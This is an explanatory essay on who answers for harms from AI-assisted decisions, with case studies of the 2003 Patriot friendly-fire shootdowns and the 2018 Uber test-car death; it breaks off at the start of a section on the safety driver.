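# "The human is ultimately responsible": criticisms of the claim and what real accountability for AI-assisted decisions would require

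## What it means to say that a human is ultimately responsible

When an AI system makes or shapes a decision that harms someone, the organisation that used it often says that a human is ultimately responsible. This means that a human, such as a soldier who approved a target, a doctor who signed a diagnosis or a safety driver in a test car, answers for the decision, rather than the AI system. Before any harm occurs, the claim works as a rule that staff may not hand a decision to a machine and then disown it. After a harm, it is used to single out a person to hold responsible. Critics mostly accept the rule but object to this second use, because the person nearest the machine may have had no real chance to prevent the harm, while those who designed, bought or rushed the system are overlooked.

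### The claim in official words

AI companies also make this claim, but armed forces have worded it more carefully than most. The first of five principles in the US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2020, commits personnel to judgment and care while they remain responsible for "the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". The department's outside advisers, the Defense Innovation Board, had proposed wider wording in their 2019 draft, *AI Principles*, which also held human beings responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems. The department dropped that word. The omission matters to anyone who reads the principle as settling who is to blame after a bad strike, because someone can be responsible for using a system, in the sense of having the authority to use it, without answering for everything that follows.

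The principles still stand. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the US Congress's audit office, describes them as the basis of the department's "Responsible AI" approach. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February. A strategy memorandum of January 2026 kept the "Responsible AI" label but prioritised speed and directed the department towards models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials concede that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

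The British version of the claim is firmer. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), humans are "unique moral agents" and so "must always be responsible" for the ethical use of AI in defence. *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, a training card produced with the ministry's laboratory, Dstl, uses the phrase "ultimately accountable". But the ministry also says that the designated duty holder, who formally takes on the risk, should not accept responsibility for a system unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to that risk. Shorter versions of the claim leave out this condition. The ministry's detailed AI policy, *JSP936 Part1*, likewise grounds responsibility in "meaningful human control", which requires that humans shape and can answer for what a system does, rather than merely appear somewhere in the process.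 If the ministry followed its own texts, it would have to withdraw the claim that a human is responsible wherever that control was missing.

### Five senses of "responsible"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains oversight using the example of a hospital where an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist reviews the tool's flags, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy. Suppose the tool misses a bleed, the radiologist agrees with it, and the patient dies.

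The tool's output and the radiologist's signature were both responsible for the death in the sense that they caused it, as a storm can. The safety officer is responsible in a second sense, that of holding a role, even when nothing goes wrong. Whether the radiologist deserves blame depends on facts that nobody has yet supplied, such as whether she skipped a check or had only twenty seconds for each scan. The hospital may owe the family compensation even if none of its staff were at fault. The sense that matters here is accountability, which requires somebody to explain to the family, a regulator or a court what happened and why, and to face consequences if the explanation is poor.

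In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Elke Schwarz traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, which ties it to the people who can demand an answer. She also notes its "performative utility" in politics, where speakers can invoke responsibility without explaining what it involves. The word's five senses make this easy. An official who says a commander is responsible may mean only that the commander holds the post, while the audience understands that someone will answer for the deaths. In law, too, one sense can apply without another. The Defense Innovation Board notes that, under the doctrine of state responsibility, the United States is answerable internationally for wrongful acts by its armed forces. This can be true whether or not any individual soldier deserves blame.

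### Control, knowledge and fair blame

The critics' central argument is about blame, and it is short:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if that person had enough control over what happened and knew enough about it.
2. When an AI system makes or shapes a decision, the named human often lacks the control, the knowledge or both.
3. So naming that human does not settle who is to blame.

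Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) state the first premise precisely in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They hold that a person is morally responsible for some aspect of the world if and only if the person has causal power over it, knows enough about the decision situation (epistemic access), and can decide what to do and follow through (self-control). Causal power excludes what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or objecting in a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. Unattractive options still count as real, so a worker who could halt a whole production line at great expense has the power to halt it.

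On this account, the claim that a human is ultimately responsible can be false as well as harsh. An overseer whose stop button doesn't work is not morally responsible for failing to stop the machine, whatever their job description. People in that position seem to notice. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than participants with one. These feelings could be self-serving, but they follow the two conditions closely.

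Hardly anyone disputes the first premise outright. The Defense Innovation Board accepted it, writing that holding commanders and operators responsible "requires certain epistemic thresholds", and it listed information about the system's behaviour, training and awareness of the situation. It compared a commander's decision to use an AI system with consent, which counts only when it is voluntary, intentional and informed. People disagree about how much control and knowledge a person needs. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) separates two standards. If blame rests on intention, the person must have had a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts. If it rests on negligence, the person need only have caused the damage and failed to avoid a reasonably foreseeable consequence. The claim is easier to defend under negligence, the lower standard, because an operator who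 never asked about a system's error rate may be to blame for not asking.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Armed forces reply that training, rules of engagement and the chain of command provide the control and the knowledge. Critics point to approvals that take seconds. This is a question of fact, and the answer can differ between systems, so it can only be settled case by case.

Another defence accepts both premises but holds that the conclusion doesn't affect the claim, because the claim is about who must answer, and people can owe an answer for things that were not their fault. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend such a duty for those who had an earlier chance to take precautions. That seems right, but it narrows the claim considerably. Someone who uses the claim this way is promising an explanation, which is worth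 little unless it comes from a person who could have arranged things differently.

### Blame that falls on the operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the cases *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its reputation. Elish says this can happen by accident or by intent.

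Her aviation case is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to France when ice crystals blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed, so the aircraft switched to Alternate Law, a mode in which the pilots fly without the computer's usual protection against a stall. A stall is the loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. One of the junior pilots, probably in panic, pulled the stick back and raised the nose, although the remedy for a stall is to lower it. The angle should have been about 3 degrees, and a stall sets in at 10, but it reached 23 degrees and later 41.

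The cockpit's design made matters worse. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the angle of attack reached 41 degrees, the computer discarded the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, and all 228 people on board died.

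French investigators found a combination of causes, including the frozen sensors, the systems' feedback, and the crew's responses, communication and training. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN waited until the second half of its story to mention that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors; this aircraft still had the old ones.

Elish looks for the explanation in aviation rules. US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and "the final authority" over it. That wording has stood for decades and courts have upheld it, although software now does most of the flying. Certification also tends to put responsibility on the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even though research has long found that people take over badly in a sudden emergency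 and that their skills fade when automation does the work. If the handover fails, only the pilot can be counted as having failed under these rules.

The case fits the label imperfectly because the crew were partly at fault. Elish grants that the pilots should have had the time and knowledge to recover, and that the manoeuvre is a basic one. But she documents how their share of the blame was distorted because public attention focused on four minutes in a cockpit rather than on years of decisions about sensors, controls and training. Her other main case, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, fits better. Operators there shut off the emergency pumps because they believed the reactor held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, and the reading they relied on was wrong. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble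 with the filters that set off the accident, but the headlines blamed human error.

### Blame kept from others

A crumple zone harms the operator, but a separate complaint concerns everyone else and can hold even when the operator escapes blame. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described four barriers to accountability for computer systems, which Elish summarises. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that no one's share stands out. The others are that developers treat bugs as a fact of nature, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for what it does.

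The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, shows that one of the two complaints can apply without the other. It gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed a certain sequence of commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose while its display indicated that it had not, and the technician then gave another. Elish uses the case as a counterexample because the technician did not become a crumple zone, partly because nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the publicity, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Nissenbaum uses the same accidents to illustrate the problem of many hands, since so many programmers and executives were involved that it was hard to see which individuals were responsible. The headline in *The New York Times* referred to a "Computer Mistake", which avoided blaming the technician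 but did not identify anyone else as responsible.

Contracts can also shield others from blame. The US government indemnifies some defence contractors against claims by injured third parties, and the Defense Innovation Board warned that this may encourage contractors to take more risk in development. A contractor may have caused the harm, and may even deserve blame for it, while the government pays.

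The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe a more active form, which they call agency laundering. A person or organisation hands a decision to a technical process and then lets that process keep others from getting an explanation. Insisting that a human made the decision can also prevent an explanation, even though it draws attention away from the machine. If every question about a targeting programme stops at the officer who approved the strike, nobody has to explain why the programme gave that officer so little information.

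### Blame that reaches no one

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the conditions for fair blame. In the past, tools left few such gaps. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an instrumental theory, under which the operator answers for a machine that works as specified and the manufacturer may answer for one that does not. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this division fails for machines that learn, because such a machine may work as designed and still do something that neither its makers nor its operator could have predicted. Robert Sparrow applied the point to autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action. He argued that neither the programmer, the commander, nor the machine could fairly be blamed for an unlawful killing, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

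Decision-support systems, which recommend options and leave the formal choice to a person, raise the same worry. Nicholas Carroll, in The Forge (2026), a publication of the Australian defence department, imagines software that mistakes a building for a military installation and recommends a strike. The operator, short of time and impressed by the system's high confidence score, authorises it. Carroll suggests that responsibility could lie with an operator who may not have understood the system's limits, developers who trained it on flawed data, a commander who approved its deployment, or nobody, because the error arose from statistical interactions that no human could have foreseen. Only the last possibility is a responsibility gap. Bad data and a rash deployment are somebody's fault, even if it is hard to prove whose. Writers on the subject sometimes use "gap" for both cases, but an investigation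 can establish who is responsible only when somebody was at fault.

Responsibility gaps can also arise without AI. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) belongs to a line of work on decision procedures that can leave no individual responsible for the outcome, such as a committee whose members rank job candidates on several criteria. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved that if a procedure of this type has no gap and does not fragment responsibility, it must be a dictatorship, in which a single member determines the result. The theorem does not transfer directly to a targeting process, which differs from a hiring committee, but it is a reason to be suspicious of any arrangement in which many people and a machine shape a decision and one person is said to be fully responsible.

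AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, also create simpler ways to lose track of the responsible person. An agent may keep running after its owner dies, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out, or someone may hide their control of it behind anonymous shell companies.

### The case for the claim

Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, argues the opposing view in Asia Times. Assaad writes that it is true but superfluous to say an AI system cannot be held accountable, because no inanimate object can be. Landmines and unguided missiles operate without human control when they are deadliest, yet nobody asks whether the landmine was at fault. In Robodebt, the Australian scandal over automated debt calculation, the misfeasance was the government's, not the software's. An AI system's flaws accumulate from the deliberate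 choices people make at each stage of its life, from planning and design through operation to maintenance. When a weapon uses AI to find targets, the people who chose to use it in that setting decide who lives and dies, not the weapon, so regulating such weapons means regulating those people.

The Defense Innovation Board reached a similar position on legal grounds. It wrote that AI systems are tools without legal or moral agency, and that the law places rights and duties on humans. It described three layers of responsibility. The first covers the people who design, buy and test a system, and the second covers the commanders and operators who use it in hostilities. The third covers what happens afterwards, when a military can punish individuals and other states can hold the country to account.

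This view is a strong objection to the idea of a responsibility gap. Engineers and commanders who know that they cannot predict how a system will behave can answer for fielding it anyway. But this supports blame only for taking a risk, which may be a lesser thing than blame for a particular death, and each of many people may have added a risk that was reasonable on its own. The landmine comparison also has limits. Whoever lays a mine knows that it will explode under anyone who steps on it, whereas the user of a learned system may not know which cases it gets wrong. And no army claims that a soldier checked each detonation, but decision-support systems come with a person who supposedly checks each decision.

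People who hold this view have little to say against the other two complaints, because they agree with them. "Some human is responsible" does not entail "this human is responsible". Assaad's chain includes designers, buyers and maintainers, and the Ministry of Defence writes that responsibility may extend to the outside companies that build or integrate a system. Anyone who holds that responsibility always lies with humans has a reason to ask which humans are responsible, and no reason to consider only the last one to press a button.

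### What an overseer needs

Organisations often describe the human's role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. Both arrangements suit systems with clear moments when somebody can step in, which some systems lack. The Ministry of Defence notes that a ship's defences may have to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a human could react, and argues that people can exercise control by setting the system's limits beforehand. Baum and colleagues find a similar difficulty with AI agents, such as one that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence each hour. If she approves every message, she gains little from the agent, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she will miss harms that build up from small steps.

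Requiring a human to approve or watch an AI system's decisions does not establish that the person can oversee them effectively. Carroll notes that a human in the loop preserves a formal line of accountability, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may leave that accountability without substance. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Oversight is nominal when the rules require a human to approve or watch but the human lacks the means to make a well-founded change to the outcome. It is substantive when the human can catch an error and stop it. Sterz and colleagues hold that an effective overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

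| Condition | What the overseer has | What it protects, in the terms of Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to examine the case before the output takes effect | Epistemic access, and in extreme cases causal power |
| Information | Evidence about the case and about the system's weaknesses | Epistemic access |
| Skill | The training and subject knowledge to recognise an error and respond to it | All four |
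| Authority | A real power to stop or change the outcome | Causal power |
| Freedom from pressure | No exhaustion, penalty or competing duty that makes refusal unreasonably hard | Self-control and fitting intentions |

How much of each a person needs depends on the task. A worker beside a factory robot needs a stop button. An admissions officer using software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the problem. Oversight can also be effective when there is very little time to act. Sterz and colleagues count someone who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before an injury, as an effective overseer. But the danger from a robot arm is visible at a glance, unlike most errors in a ranking of applicants.

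An overseer needs information besides the system's own output. A judge who sees a high risk score tends to notice evidence that supports it. One remedy is to have people form a view before they see the score, although users like such systems less. More explanation does not help an overseer who has no time to read it.

Training that exposes overseers to a system's errors can make them better at spotting errors later, whereas long experience of a reliable system can make them worse. It is rational to attend to other work when a machine is nearly always right, but the habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness. An organisation that praises a system's accuracy to its overseers therefore weakens the oversight it relies on.

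Pressure is the condition hardest to capture in formal rules, because the overseer's authority may look complete on paper. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both guard against unfair hiring software and invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people whom the software ranks lower, the two duties conflict. Accountability can also create pressure to agree with the system. People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but if they must file a report only when they override the system, agreeing becomes the safe choice.

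The five conditions leave out one item on Sterz and colleagues' list, fitting intentions. An overseer who has time, information, skill, authority and freedom from pressure may still be lazy or malicious, and then it is fair to blame them for the harm. The five conditions mostly depend on the people who set the pace of work, choose the display, pay for the training and decide what happens to people who refuse. If a condition was missing when an error got through, those people must explain why it was missing.

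## The Patriot missile friendly-fire deaths of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three aircrew. The Patriot fires interceptor missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles, and it can carry out most of an engagement by itself. Soldiers at the consoles had the formal power to stop both shots. Whether they could have used that power well depends on what they saw, how long they had and what they could check.

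### How a Patriot battery engages a target

A battery's radar scans the sky, and its computer classifies each object and shows it to the crew as a symbol. The classification depends partly on the object's flight path and partly on Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system that sends aircraft a coded radio query, which equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. Two soldiers sit in a truck-mounted control station. One selects a track to start identifying the object, and the other, an officer, controls the engagement. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries.

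*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system then fires only if an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, which puts the human on the loop. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, thinks the system's major problem is that the automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement under way.

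Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no aircraft fly. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, units were told not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step. According to Hawley, the Army was overconfident after the war and began to rely on the automatic mode.

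### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

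The symbol was wrong, but the crew had little reason to doubt it. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested it before the flight and found it working.

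The battery could in principle have identified the aircraft by other means. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Scott McCarthy, who analysed the accident in an MIT thesis, points out that the battery therefore depended on a single source of identification, the encrypted Mode 4 signal, which failed.

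The crew could also have waited. The inquiry judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any further launch. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

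On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which drew on a summary by US Central Command, a Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery, closer to the front, then detected the aircraft and concluded that it was itself under attack, and each unit's report made the others more confident that they were tracking a missile.

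*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives a fuller account that relies partly on unnamed Army sources. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion and watched false missiles appear on its screens in the weeks before. This one looked different because the display showed a launch point in Iraq, a predicted impact on the battery's own position, and tracking by several batteries at once.

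That agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". Agreement between radars is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake together, and here the use of several radars may have caused the mistake. An operator could have caught it by pressing a tab that showed whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs's sources say that the interceptors launched before anyone could check.

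Accounts differ on who decided to fire. According to the Post, the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley writes that the officer directing the battle there ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher that returned to ready would fire at once. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to shoot, even though a human gave the last command before White's death.

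Riggs describes two other episodes in which crews in better conditions held fire. That same night, a battery about 100 miles further back had orders to launch at the other F/A-18 in White's flight, but its officers had more time, looked at the flight data and did not launch. The next day, the battery that had killed White saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its screen at once, though the tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

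### What the inquiries found and who was punished

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The panel also thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than this war, in which crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With those numbers, a system that mistook only one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would report about as many false missiles as real ones.

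Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory studied the crews. His article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes two faults. Developers had automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the result, without asking whether people could do that job. Crews then showed automation bias. But Hawley was careful not to blame them too much, because they did what the Army had trained them to do. The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot's developers and users for "blind faith in technology". It also criticised Patriot training for putting rote drills before critical thinking. Hawley had warned of much of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the war, a specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

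The military disciplined nobody. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence by the Tornado battery's crew. In White's case, Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, although its summary also described a breach of procedure in bringing the launchers to launch status, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer in the command centre for failing to abort the interceptors after launch. Hawley considered a reprimand unwarranted and the recommendation a clear case of hindsight bias. White's father, a former military pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

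The crews therefore did not become a moral crumple zone, though the officer in the command centre came close. It is less clear who did answer for the deaths. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" for the loss of the Tornado, which is a fair summary of the inquiry. But many people can be at fault for an accident with many causes. Somebody approved criteria broad enough to include a descending jet, and somebody let a known IFF problem persist. The published findings describe such failings without identifying anyone who had to justify them, which is a failure of accountability rather than a responsibility gap.

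### Why a veto lasting seconds is weak

Suppose the crew facing the Tornado had doubted the symbol and asked battalion headquarters about it. The timeline below uses the inquiry's limit of about one minute. The other times are illustrative, with everyone answering immediately.

| Seconds after the symbol appears | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The crew read the symbol and get no reply to the IFF query |
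| 10–30 | Their question goes to the neighbouring battery and on to headquarters |
| 30–50 | Headquarters looks for a friendly aircraft in that position |
| 50–70 | The answer comes back through the neighbouring battery |
| About 60 | The time to decide runs out |

With a direct data link or the Mode 1 codes, the crew might easily have made an independent check within the minute. Their equipment, which they had not chosen, determined whether they had enough time.

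More time does not help much if the information is poor. In 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about four minutes after it appeared on their radar. Several had wrongly reported that it was descending. One explanation in *Machine Failing* is that they misread falling range figures as altitude on a badly designed display. The official investigation report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the system.

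Attention is another difficulty. Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air-defence chief, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people find it very hard to stay alert when nothing unusual happens for long periods.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine does it properly. The operator must also handle the cases the designers could not automate, which tend to be the hardest, with skills that have faded from disuse. Operators of an automated system can therefore need more skill than operators of a manual one. After 1991, the Army instead reduced Patriot crews' experience and training.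 Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

Even an alert expert may have good reason not to use the veto. In 1991, a Scud that a Patriot battery had failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. An operator might therefore expect a real missile to kill 28 people and a mistaken launch to kill an aircraft's crew of two. If the probability that the missile is real is *p*, holding fire leads to 28*p* expected deaths and firing leads to 2(1 − *p*). Firing is the less deadly choice whenever *p* is above 1/15, or about 7%, so an operator who believed that nine in ten missile symbols were false should still fire.

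This calculation assumes that the interceptor would work and that a missile would do as much harm as the one at Dhahran, so the true threshold may be higher. Even so, to justify a veto, an operator who suspects an error may have to become almost certain of it within seconds, while the screen shows a missile heading for them.

### The reply from speed and human error

Defenders of automatic weapons can accept all this and still argue that some attacks leave no time for human approval. Hawley agrees, citing the case of many ballistic missiles arriving at once. The Patriot also did its main job in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success against the nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

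Requiring approval can be dangerous too. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile could arrive before the authorisation did. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Some people argue for exempting missile defence from approval rules because of the same concern about speed, and a 2026 House bill on military AI includes such an exemption.

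Another reply is that soldiers without such systems also shoot the wrong people. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case from August 2009, when Ray Ramos's US Army Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

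His mistake resembles the one that killed White, because in both cases several sources agreed and were all wrong. Pilots also make such errors, so having a human decide does not guarantee against them. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 in the Middle East in December 2026, although the investigation is still under way.

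It does affect what the human can answer for. Ramos chose to give an order, and his men would not have fired without it, so he is describing what happened when he says the decision was his. If Hawley's account is correct, the officer in the Patriot command centre could not truthfully say the same. Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by combining sensor data and pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it decide to kill.

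He does allow that autonomous weapons may work in "low-clutter environments", including structured airspace, and he contrasts the predictable sky with the chaos of a city street. The Patriot deaths suggest that this concession is too broad. The sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft, and Hawley describes the lower airspace in which Patriot operates as cluttered and ambiguous. Two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units in that war were against friendly aircraft. A better test than ground or sky is how often a weapon will meet something harmless that looks like a target.

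### Where judgment could have come earlier

If the last minute is too short for people to exercise judgment, they have to do so beforehand. The British inquiry thought that the classification criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons that Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria might cause a battery to miss an unexpected weapon, but officers had far longer than a minute to weigh that risk.

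They could also have changed the rules. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. If Patriot could not tell aircraft from missiles, he said, it needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". Commanders could have barred a battery from firing independently until its communications equipment arrived. Planners could have routed returning aircraft away from the batteries. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off, which might have revealed the Tornado's IFF fault before the aircraft flew back.

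The Army had ample warning. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report that found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in Patriot tests. In a later exercise, a battery would have shot down four F-16s if its simulated missiles had been real. Ghost tracks were harder to predict during development, but a battery in Jordan had seen false missiles before the invasion. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, nobody passed this on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The people who received these warnings knew more than the crews, and those with authority over rules and equipment had more control, so they deserve more of the blame.

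The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which makes the system wait for an operator's explicit consent before it engages a track. It also taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not substantially longer, that operators still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

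## The Uber test-car death of 2018 and the prosecution of its safety driver

The US military disciplined nobody for the Patriot deaths, but prosecutors charged the safety driver after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had written the software that was driving the car. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. Her case is harder for critics of the claim that the human is ultimately responsible, because she was at fault.

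### What the software detected

At 9:58 pm on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road outside a crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 44 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the final seconds. The sequence below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

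| Seconds before impact | What the software classified Herzberg as | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and along the neighbouring lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
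| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, which took 2.1 seconds under full braking, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It estimated an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore treated her as a new object that had never moved. The software also wasn't designed to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for people doing so.

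The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then hold off braking for one second, a feature called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. Vasquez got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

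The software's earlier errors in predicting her path did more harm than the one-second pause, which probably made little difference by itself. Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum deceleration Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that, under the same limits, braking without the pause would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

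The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the standard car either missed it or slowed down considerably. After Herzberg's death, Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radars' frequency, and it left Volvo's braking on.

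### What Vasquez did and could have done

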